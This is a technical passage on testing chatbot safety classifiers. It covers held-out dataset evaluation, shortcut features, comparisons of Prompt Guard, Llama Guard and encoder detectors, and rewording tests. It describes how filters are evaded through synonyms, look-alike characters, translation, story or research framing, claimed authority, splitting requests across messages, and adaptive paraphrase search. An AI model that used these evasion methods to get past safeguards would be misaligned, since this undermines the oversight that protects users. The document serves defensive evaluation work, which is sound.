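When a classifier flags a request for illegal instructions but is uncertain, the best response is usually to answer in general terms. A novelist who asks about forged prescriptions, for instance, needs no more than that. Refusal is appropriate when the user names a victim or asks for a working procedure with no plausible honest use. Verification is less useful here than for cyberattack requests, because few professions need instructions for committing a crime.

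The worst cases need a separate category with a much lower threshold for blocking. Anthropic's weapons classifiers are one example. Another is its first biology classifier for Fable 5, which was overbroad. Anthropic accepted this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access by weeks or months. Few operators would have reason to accept so many false alarms for questions about shoplifting or forged tickets.

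The developers' published figures on live filters are hard to compare, and none gives both recall and a false positive rate on real traffic.

| Developer and subject | What happens after a flag | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, self-harm | Banner with crisis services | No error rate for the classifier |
| OpenAI, self-harm | Safer model, access to hotlines | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages |
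| Anthropic, cyberattack (Fable 5) | Notice to the user, answer from Opus 4.8 | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
| OpenAI, cyberattack (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Answer from GPT-5.2 | "Very small portion" of traffic expected |
| Anthropic, weapons (Sonnet 4.5 trial) | Refusal | 0.05% of traffic flagged, right or wrong |

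## Testing on datasets absent from training

Developers often test a classifier on a random share of the collection that supplied its training data. The test texts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same sources as the training texts, which can make the test far too easy. For example, a developer might combine 5,000 harmful one-line questions with 5,000 harmless emails from a company archive, where every email opens with a subject line. A random split puts both sources in the training and test data, so a classifier that flags any text without a subject line will get every test example right. On a live chatbot, where almost nobody types a subject line, the same classifier would flag nearly every message.

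According to its paper, Reflex-Guard's harmless prompts come from a single source, which encourages this kind of shortcut. Adding sources does not prevent it if each one is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, because a classifier can still infer the label from the source. A stricter test is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test only on that dataset.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

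Fomin (2026) ran this test in *When Benchmarks Lie* on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails, documents or the output of software tools. The harmless texts include business emails and ordinary questions. Fomin merged two datasets that had the same set-up, leaving six with only malicious texts, five with only harmless texts and six with both.

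The main classifier is logistic regression on a chatbot's hidden state at the end of the user's message. Fomin trained it on 16 datasets, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this for every dataset. For comparison, he also split the collection at random into five parts and tested a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The table gives the ROC AUC for both methods.

| Chatbot model | Random split | Whole dataset held out | Reported drop in points |
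|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two values for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points.) A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that a malicious text scores below a harmless one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

Part of the drop may come from how the held-out figure is calculated. It ranks scores from 17 separately trained classifiers together, and the same score may mean different things from different classifiers. Accuracy on a single dataset avoids that problem, and it fell too. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. The largest fall, from 94.5% to 69.1%, was on an evenly balanced set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, where guessing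 would give 50%. On a set of ordinary business emails, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. These comparisons are approximate because the two tests used different samples from each dataset.

The two datasets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, come closest to what an intent classifier has to detect. When Fomin held out each in turn, the Llama-based classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. When he removed both from training, the share caught across the two fell from 71% to 45%, so the classifier had relied on one to recognise the other. Results also varied with the chatbot model the classifier was based on. On a dataset of attacks hidden in tool results, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% and the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

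### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites each hidden state as a list of 131,072 numbers, of which about 47 are active for any one token. Ideally each number, called a feature, stands for one concept, such as role play. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% using the hidden states themselves and about 14% for always naming the largest dataset.

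To find features that work only because of a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after removing each dataset from training:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* with all datasets present, *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset *i*, and *r*ⱼ is its retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and 1.9, 1.6 and 0.1 without the first, second and third datasets respectively. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, because nearly all of its weight depended on the third dataset.

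Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off: it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts as on harmless ones, so they would have seemed useful if judged by those frequencies alone.

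The shortcuts do not explain the drop by themselves. Removing all 14 changed the ROC AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Low retention also does not always indicate a shortcut. If two features carry the same information, training may divide the weight between them differently whenever the data change.

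### Why the usual remedies failed

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the sources of its training data. The table shows how much each method changed the overall result on held-out datasets, in percentage points. All but the last method used Llama.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
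| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless texts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset did the most harm, which helps to explain why the other attempts failed. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, the result hardly changed. The safety classifier also had 9.2% of its weight in the dataset directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. For example, an email layout is a clue to certain datasets, but real attackers also hide instructions in emails. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21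 points and lowered it on attacks hidden in tool results by 34 points.

The weighting methods are limited because they change how much each existing dataset counts without adding any new kind of text. Fomin did not search all possible settings, so more tuning might make one of the remedies work better.

A later method, described in *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), helped somewhat. It adds a short instruction after the user's message telling the chatbot to classify it, and takes the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction so it does not affect the chatbot's answer. On datasets held out of training, ROC AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin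 do not claim to have closed the gap, and the method cannot help an encoder such as PhoBERT, which does not follow instructions.

### Who did the research

Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and *When Benchmarks Lie* compares his classifier with other companies' filters. It is also a workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. However, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), researchers at three universities, had already found the same weakness in *False Sense of Security*. They trained hidden-state classifiers on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new texts from those two datasets, but caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, which was not in the training data. The result depended on the chatbot model and the harmful dataset used for training.

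Wang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts the classifiers were using. On familiar datasets, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the hidden-state classifiers, mostly scoring above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the form of the sentence. The hidden-state classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the form of the sentences, the classifiers got between 83% and 100% right. They had partly learned that harmful datasets consist of short instructions and questions, but harmless requests, such as those for recipes, often take the same form.

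### Prompt Guard and Llama Guard on the same texts

Fomin ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 on his collection, along with an ordinary Llama model told to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives the percentage of texts each one flagged. The last column shows results for his own classifier, tested on held-out datasets with a threshold of 0.5.

| Type of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama as judge | Fomin's classifier |
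|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| Instructions hidden in emails or documents | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 |
| Attacks through tool results | not tested | not tested | 21.5 | 99.2 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 79.2 |
| Harmless texts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Meta built Prompt Guard to detect attempts to override instructions, so its 36.7% on plainly harmful requests is not a failure. Llama Guard classifies content by hazard, so it catches these requests but isn't designed to flag someone who tries to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. An intent classifier's task is closer to Llama Guard's.

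An operator running both filters would flag at most 3.4% of the harmless texts and at least 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests. The filters would catch between 48.5% and 77.4% of the jailbreaks, depending on how many of the same ones both catch.

The filters' detection rates are hard to compare because each filter has a different false positive rate, so Fomin also adjusted his classifier's threshold to match each rival's rate. At Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3.0%, his classifier caught more jailbreaks than Llama Guard (55.6% against 28.9%) but far fewer plainly harmful requests (63.9% against 97.4%). At Prompt Guard's rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.5% of hidden instructions, while Prompt Guard caught 37.3%. This contradicts the paper's claim that hidden-state classifiers outperform Prompt Guard on hidden instructions at equal false positive rates.

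Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction may come from a source shortcut. Every text in that dataset begins with the same instruction telling the chatbot to protect a password, and Fomin gave the filters the whole text. Prompt Guard may have flagged the texts because of that instruction, regardless of what the user wrote after it. Testing this would require harmless messages with the same opening, and the dataset has none.

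*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports a much worse result for a smaller Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, whose F1 was zero on every jailbreak test. The paper attributes this to the model's categories, which could plausibly explain missed attempts to override instructions but not the zero on a test made up almost entirely of plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and similar sources. The larger Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so an error in the set-up seems more likely.

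### Do encoders have the same weakness?

Fomin tested two other detectors, from ProtectAI and deepset, both fine-tuned versions of the encoder DeBERTa-v3-base. ProtectAI's detector flagged none of the plainly harmful requests, 8% of the hidden instructions and 4.2% of the harmless texts. Deepset's flagged almost every attack, but also 82.4% of the harmless texts. Fomin used both as released and did not retrain them with datasets held out, so the results do not show how much worse either performs on unfamiliar data. Both were built to detect injections, which explains why ProtectAI's missed the harmful requests. Deepset's false alarms are better evidence that an encoder can fail badly on unfamiliar sources.

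*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* provides a more direct test. DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned on prompts from nine sources, had a recall of 95.5% on a random share of the same collection. When it was trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five, recall fell to 47.9%. F1 is uninformative on the second test, because 97% of the prompts are malicious and a filter that flagged everything would score 0.985. The four training sources contain many jailbreaks, while the five test sources consist mainly of plain requests, so the kind of prompt changed along with the source.

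DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.969 on the five test sources after training on a random 70% of the prompts from all nine sources. That training set probably included most of the test prompts, so the score may not show that an encoder can classify them without having seen them. Fine-tuned encoders appear to share the weakness of hidden-state classifiers, but it is unknown how much an intent classifier's F1 drops on datasets absent from training. Nobody appears to have measured this for PhoBERT.

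A threshold chosen on one dataset can also fail on another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Each detector's threshold was set to flag about 1% (roughly four) of the 399 harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept for the other datasets. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and datasets.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, a decision-tree classifier based on word counts gave a confidently harmless score to 72% of the attacks from sources absent from its training data. These scores were close to zero, not just below the threshold, so a system that sends only uncertain cases to a slower model would not send it these attacks.

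A calibration check can also miss the problem. In a set of 838 documents, 60 of which contained hidden scams or misinformation, one Prompt Guard model had an average calibration error of 0.06, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The average was low because most of the documents were harmless.

### Choosing datasets to hold out

A developer who fine-tunes PhoBERT can hold out whole datasets with little extra work, since each additional test only requires another training run. A held-out dataset should contain both harmful and harmless texts in the same format, because false alarms can only be measured on harmless texts. All translations of one English prompt also have to be on the same side of the train/test split, as they were in SEALGuard's test. The developer could hold out the Vietnamese prompts that native speakers wrote for SEA-SafeguardBench.

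Newly written prompts are useful because no developer can have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, and every model did substantially worse on the new ones. The new prompts were also harder, because they presented harmful requests as professional work, whereas the public ones were mostly explicit.

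Some apparent errors on a held-out dataset are disagreements about labels. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that safety datasets use inconsistent categories. If a dataset labels a crime novelist's question harmful but the developer's rules do not, a classifier that correctly follows those rules will be scored as having missed a harmful request. The developer should therefore read a sample of the errors before retraining, and relabel the examples whose labels conflict with the developer's rules.

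## Testing with reworded requests

A rewording test changes the form of a request but keeps what the user is asking for. The tester takes a set of harmful requests, writes each one in several other ways and counts how many versions the classifier still flags. This imitates a user who asks again in different words after a refusal. It also isolates the effect of wording. A held-out dataset differs from the training data in subject, source and wording at once, so a fall in recall could come from any of the three.

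### Six kinds of rewording

Some rewordings change only words or characters. A user may choose a synonym, misspell a word, leave out Vietnamese accents or type characters that look like ordinary letters. The tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar spelling into short pieces that carry little of the word's meaning, so a classifier that relied on one alarming word may no longer recognise it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which look-alike and invisible characters cut the accuracy of a hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%. Software can undo many of these changes by converting the text to a standard form before classifying it, but synonyms are harder to undo because they are ordinary words.

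Rewriting a blunt question as a news report, a story or a chat message changes its style, or register. This moves the vector for the whole text, because an encoder represents style as well as subject. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier can depend on style without its developer noticing.

Translation replaces nearly every token. An encoder trained on one language receives text in another mostly as word fragments, and its score can rise or fall. A multilingual encoder should place a translation near the original, but the translation of a request that scored just above the threshold may still score below it.

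A frame surrounds the request with other material, such as a story, a research project or a long document. Even if the request's own words stay the same, the frame may shift the vector, as it did with the 60 framed requests that Reflex-Guard missed, or push the request past the encoder's token limit. A chatbot's software can also add a frame when it looks up documents, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares guard models' verdicts on the same query with and without this kind of context. Zhuang, Jin and colleagues showed in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (2025) that changing how a request presents its purpose can also mislead defences that analyse intent.

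Pressure adds claims about the user or the consequences, such as a professional title, a threat or a plea. It may make a chatbot comply, because the chatbot has learned to follow instructions, but an encoder-based filter only turns the extra words into vectors, so the same pressure can affect the two differently. If the filter's training data contain many jailbreaks with threats, a threat will probably raise the filter's score. A professional title could lower the score if titles appear mostly in harmless examples.

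A user can also split a request across several messages. Each message then has its own vector, and perhaps none of them represents anything harmful, so the test has to score whole conversations. One fair rule is to count the request as caught if the classifier flags any message before the chatbot has enough information to give the harmful answer.

### A Bengali test of style, language and authority

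Real rewordings often combine several of these changes, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with 879 prompts in English and Bengali, writing harmful requests in five versions. They tested 18 chatbots but no intent classifiers, and a language model graded the answers.

| Version of the request | Partly or fully harmful answers | Fully harmful answers |
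|---|---|---|
| Plain question in English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a claimed researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, in the style of a newspaper report | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, as a casual message | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, from a claimed institution | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Style had the largest effect. In matched pairs, the newspaper version drew a partly or fully harmful answer 17 percentage points more often than the casual one. Islam and colleagues found an effect of 13 points for language and about 3 points for claimed authority in English.

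The figure for language is doubtful because it compares a plain English question with a Bengali newspaper report, which differs in style as well as language. When both versions were presented as coming from an institution, Bengali raised the rate by only 4.4 points. Casual Bengali drew fewer harmful answers than plain English did. The 17 points for style don't measure style alone either, since the casual messages also asked for help with a personal problem or emergency.

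The newspaper versions drew more partly harmful answers than the plain English questions did, but fewer fully harmful ones. They drew more of both than the casual Bengali messages did. One researcher read 200 of the partly or fully harmful answers to newspaper-style requests and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles. The study included no harmless Bengali prompts, so it can't show whether a chatbot that refused more of these requests would also refuse honest journalists.

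An intent classifier could have a similar weakness if newspaper prose appears mostly in the harmless examples in its training data. A Vietnamese test should therefore include harmful requests in formal prose as well as in chat language.

### The test procedure

The tester starts with harmful requests that were not used in training, covering self-harm, cyberattack and illegal instructions. The set should include requests that the classifier misses in their original wording, because leaving them out would inflate its recall. Each harmful request also needs a benign look-alike.

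Chatbots often refuse to reword a harmful request or soften it in the process. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used translation software and simple language rules for three of their four kinds of rewording. They needed a language model only for the fourth, which turned a request into an indirect or hypothetical question. They prepared every version in advance, so each of the five chatbots they tested received identical text. The three translated kinds share the same software, so they probably resemble one another more than rewordings by different people would.

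Reviewers check that each reworded request still asks for the same thing as the original. The tester scores the requests that pass this check, using the same model and threshold as the live filter. Lowering the threshold after seeing the results would hide the losses in detection.

An encoder normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a changed verdict must come from the rewording. A chatbot's answers can vary between runs, so Zhou and colleagues measured this by sending two chatbots the original wording of 370 harmful requests, five times each. No request that had received a safe answer received an unsafe one on a repeat, so chance variation doesn't explain those two chatbots' results.

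The last step compares the outcomes for each request before and after rewording. GPT-4o-mini gave usable harmful content for 24 requests in Chinese that it had handled safely in English, and for 2 requests it did so only in English. The other 344 requests had the same outcome in both languages, so the evidence for a difference comes from the 26 that changed. Chance would hardly ever produce a split of 24 to 2. Zhou and colleagues made 20 such comparisons between an original and one kind of rewording. Six showed a reliable difference, and of those, only the comparison of GPT-4o-mini in English and Chinese showed the chatbot becoming less safe.

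The tester has to reword the benign look-alikes in the same way, because otherwise a classifier that flags anything unusual would seem to withstand every rewording. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with HyPE, a filter for prompts to image generators. HyPE learns from harmless prompts alone and flags any prompt whose vector lies too far from theirs. When the team translated its English test prompts into Spanish, French and Italian, recall fell from 98% to between 84% and 90%, and precision fell from 98% to between 73% and 78%. Because the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the false positive rate must have risen from about 2% to between 24% and 33%, a larger change than the drop in recall.

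Style can also change both error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four guard models on 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, before and after a language model rewrote them in other styles. The test used answers instead of requests, and the guards are much larger than an encoder. When the answers were rewritten as stories, the miss rate of the guard from the HarmBench project rose from 12% to 36% and its false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%, apparently because the story form made it less likely to flag anything. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer harmful answer but raised three more false alarms.

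### Three measures from one test

Suppose a classifier flags 190 of 200 harmful requests as written. A tester then rewords each of the 200 requests five times, and the classifier flags 820 of the 1,000 rewordings. It misses at least one rewording for 76 of the 190 requests it originally flagged.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the original wording | 190 / 200 | 95% |
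| Average recall on the rewordings | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| Label flip rate | 76 / 190 | 40% |
| Worst-case recall | (190 − 76) / 200 | 57% |

Average recall is the chance that the filter catches one randomly chosen rewording. Worst-case recall is the share of requests that the filter catches in every wording, including the original. It follows from the recall on the original wording, *R*, and the flip rate, *F*:

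$$R_{\text{worst}} = R\,(1-F) = 0.95\times 0.60 = 0.57$$

Researchers who study attacks on text classifiers use other names for similar measures. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) uses "attack success rate" for the share of texts for which an attack finds a version that misleads the classifier, which is similar to the flip rate here. Accuracy after attack corresponds to worst-case recall.

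The gap between 82% and 57% depends on how the misses are spread across requests. If every rewording had an independent 18% chance of getting through, 63% of requests would have at least one miss. In the example, the actual share is between 38% and 43%, depending on the ten requests the classifier missed from the start. The misses therefore cluster on certain requests, and the tester should read those first.

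Papers also calculate flip rates differently. The 40% figure counts a request once, however many of its rewordings get through. Counting every rewording of the 190 requests separately would give the same classifier a rate between 14% and 19%. Papers also differ in which direction of change they count, since a rewording can make a classifier catch a request it had missed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* reports changed verdicts, changes for the worse and the share of harmful queries missed as separate figures. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrases also change some verdicts of six much larger guard models.

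Small tests also give imprecise flip rates. With 190 requests, a measured flip rate of 40% has a 95% interval of about 33% to 47%. If only 20 of the requests concern self-harm, a 40% rate for that category has an interval of roughly 20% to 60%, which is too wide for choosing between two classifiers.

An honest user usually asks once, in their own words, so the average false positive rate over many wordings is a fairly good measure of how often honest users are wrongly flagged. Someone determined to get a harmful answer can try several wordings and needs only one to work, so worst-case recall is a better measure than average recall of how well the classifier stops them.

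Zhou and colleagues measured how often each chatbot gave usable harmful content in response to 370 harmful requests, and how many of 250 harmless prompts it answered as written but refused in at least one other wording. Their results show how far the two measures can differ.

| Chatbot | Harmful requests answered as written | In the worst single wording | In at least one of five wordings | Harmless prompts newly refused |
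|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse on average with any rewording than with the original, but nearly twice as many requests got through in at least one wording as in the original alone, because different requests got through in different wordings. On average, a single wording revealed 53% of the failures that all five revealed together, and three wordings revealed 85%. A sixth would probably have revealed more, since adding wordings can never raise worst-case recall. A published worst-case figure therefore means little unless the number of rewordings is also reported.

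Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are between things that aren't comparable. The same problem appears in the studies that Chai and colleagues review, where rephrasing by a language model misled one encoder 15.7% of the time and another 90.7% of the time. These figures don't show which encoder is harder to mislead, because one looked for misinformation and the other for hate speech, and the rephrasing methods also differed.

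### When a rewording changes the meaning

If a rewording no longer asks for anything harmful, a classifier that lets it through has made no mistake. The test still counts a miss unless the meaning check removes that version. Worst-case recall suffers most because one faulty version in five is enough to spoil a request's result. Imagine a perfect classifier and a check that wrongly accepts harmless versions, so that 10% of the rewordings in the test are harmless. The classifier passes all of those and flags the rest. Its average recall appears to be 90%, but if the faulty versions fall at random, its worst-case recall appears to be only 59%:

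$$(1-0.10)^5 \approx 0.59$$

Automatic checks have accepted sets of reworded texts in which far more than 10% had changed meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to mislead text classifiers. Manual scoring found that only 11% of the entry's reworded texts had kept their meaning. Some of the others changed a fact or reversed a claim. The automatic check compared texts sentence by sentence and averaged the results, so one reversed sentence in a long text hardly lowered the score.

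A faulty check can also favour the more aggressive rewording method. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), a paraphrasing model trained to mislead a classifier of financial texts succeeded about eight times as often as it had before that training. Human readers found that the correct label still applied to 59% of the trained model's sampled rewordings and to all of the untrained model's. If the samples are representative, the trained model's real success rate is closer to five times the untrained model's. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that several methods for rewording reviews also misled classifiers partly by changing the opinion expressed.

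According to *SPARTA* (2025), many studies check whether a rewording keeps the original meaning by comparing sentence embeddings, and discard it if the cosine similarity falls below a cutoff. Others use a language model to judge, though its reliability is an open question. A similarity cutoff is a poor fit for intent classifiers because a harmful request and its benign look-alike can have very similar embeddings. The cutoff can also make a classifier look better than it is, because it discards rewordings that move the embedding a long way, which are more likely to mislead a classifier built on embeddings.

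People are a better check if they are asked the right question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, since readers may call two texts similar when only a few crucial words differ. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) adds that readers of long texts need to see the changed passages marked. Instructions can also be too lenient. The annotators for *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) could accept two texts as having the same meaning even if they were only partly equivalent, so a request for a method and a question about its history might pass as the same.

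For an intent classifier, it is more precise to ask whether a complete answer to the reworded request would give the user the same help as a complete answer to the original. Reviewers must also follow the operator's labelling rules on stated purposes. Under these rules, saying that the text is for a novel may change the label of a request about forged prescriptions, but not the label of a request for a method of self-harm.

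Eiras and colleagues had people label the rewritten answers without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels agreed in 99% to 100% of cases, so changes in meaning can hardly explain the guards' errors. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check their rewordings. It rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed-language versions as keeping their intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Excluding the versions classified as having changed intent lowered the share of requests that got through Gemini 2.5 Pro in at least one wording only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The model that checked the rewordings also graded the chatbots' answers, so its mistakes could affect both the check and the grades.

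A tester who can't check every reworded request can check a sample and use it to correct the total, as *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does with its "real" attack success rate. The sample should include flagged versions as well as missed ones, because removing faulty versions only from the misses would overstate recall.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the tester writes all the rewordings before the classifier scores any of them. Every classifier gets the same texts, so the results can be used to compare different classifiers or two versions of one classifier. If the texts resemble real requests, the results also show how well the classifier handles ordinary variation in wording. The classifier's worst result on five fixed rewordings of a request estimates how it would do against a person who tries five times without learning from the refusals.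 A fixed test loses its value once a developer has trained on its texts.

In an adaptive test, each new rewording depends on the classifier's response to the last one. The tester may see only whether a request got through, as a user of a live service does, or may have access to the classifier's scores and the whole model. Adaptive tests are the only good evidence that a filter resists people who keep trying. That evidence covers only the method, number of attempts and level of access tested, since a better method might succeed. Adaptive tests also produce different texts for each classifier, which makes comparisons between classifiers less direct.

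Chai and colleagues ran adaptive tests on encoders, assuming that the attacker knows the classifier's details. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise rumours in tweets about news events and applied four rewording programs. Changes to characters misled BERT in 57% of cases, synonyms in 58% and rephrasing by a language model in 44%. A program that combined several levels of change reached 75%. These rates are high, but detecting rumours is a different task from detecting intent, and tweets leave little room for the long framings that people use with chatbots.

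*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes a benchmark of 990 prompts at three levels (benign, borderline and harmful) and over 5,000 disguised prompts. Some of the disguised prompts have altered characters or encoded text, some use story templates, and some come from a language model that refined its wording through repeated queries. These refined prompts are adapted only to the system that answered the queries. In HyPE's tests, for example, one set of prompts came from a program that had learned to get past a simple word-matching filter. HyPE caught 67% of the harmful ones, but the prompts had not been adapted to HyPE.

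Maljkovic and colleagues also ran two tests that adapted to HyPE. One used a program that paraphrases part of a prompt in another style, checking the filter's verdicts as it goes. They ran it separately against each of five filters. The table shows recall on prompts that mostly describe nudity or violence.

| Filter | Original prompts | 40% paraphrased | 60% paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 58% |
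| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% | 57% |
| Latent Guard | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 0% | 0% |

HyPE had the highest recall of the five, and Maljkovic and colleagues call it the most robust. But at the stronger setting it led NSFW-Classifier by only one point, and its recall had fallen by 40 points, compared with 23 for NSFW-Classifier. HyPE's main advantage was fewer false alarms. Its precision stayed at 97%, while NSFW-Classifier's was 62%.

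In the other adaptive test, the program had full access to HyPE and searched for prompts that stayed close in meaning to a harmful original but that HyPE would classify as safe. A setting controlled how much the search favoured getting past the filter over keeping the meaning. HyPE caught 99% of 1,000 prompts at the lowest setting, 35% at a middle setting and 12% at the highest. The paper argues that the prompts at the high settings had lost most of their harmful content, and concludes that evading HyPE requires giving up the harmful intent.

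The paper supports this with sample prompts and images, but it doesn't report how many prompts stayed harmful at each setting. Its own style test is also evidence against the claim, because HyPE missed a third or more of the prompts reworded by a paraphrasing program that the paper describes as preserving meaning. Either many of those prompts had lost their harmful meaning, or users can evade HyPE while keeping it. Having people judge whether the missed prompts were still harmful could settle the question.

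## Training a classifier to withstand rewording

When a test shows that a classifier misses reworded requests, the obvious remedy is to train it on reworded requests. The developer writes several other versions of each labelled request and gives them the original's label. Researchers call this data augmentation.

Augmentation helps a classifier recognize the forms used in the reworded copies and, to some extent, similar forms. If a plain harmful request scores 0.9 and its newspaper version scores 0.3, training on the newspaper version raises that version's score and the scores of other texts with nearby vectors. But ten versions of a request for a forged prescription add no new subjects to the training data, and they do little to prepare the classifier for a kind of rewording that none of them use.

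### Reworded copies in the training data

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of extra training data for the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large. They trained it on WildGuardMix to reproduce the judgements of Llama Guard 3 and averaged the results over four public test sets and three runs.

| Training data | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 0.727 | 0.796 |
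| Plus copies with random changes to words | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Plus 100,000 new harmful requests | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The random changes replaced words with synonyms and inserted, swapped or deleted others. They raised AUPRC but lowered F1, so the encoder may have needed a new decision threshold. Random deletion can also remove a "not" and reverse a text's meaning while its label stays the same. The new requests written by a language model raised both AUPRC and F1, though F1 rose by less than one point. They added new subjects as well as new wording, which may be why they helped more.

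A developer has to reword the harmless examples too. *HaloGuard 1.0* at first translated only the harmful examples in its training data. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The final data contain both harmful and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages, including Vietnamese. Many of the harmless prompts share a topic and much of their vocabulary with a harmful prompt but have a legitimate purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* also applied the same role play, claims of authority and text encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the classifier couldn't infer the label from these features alone.

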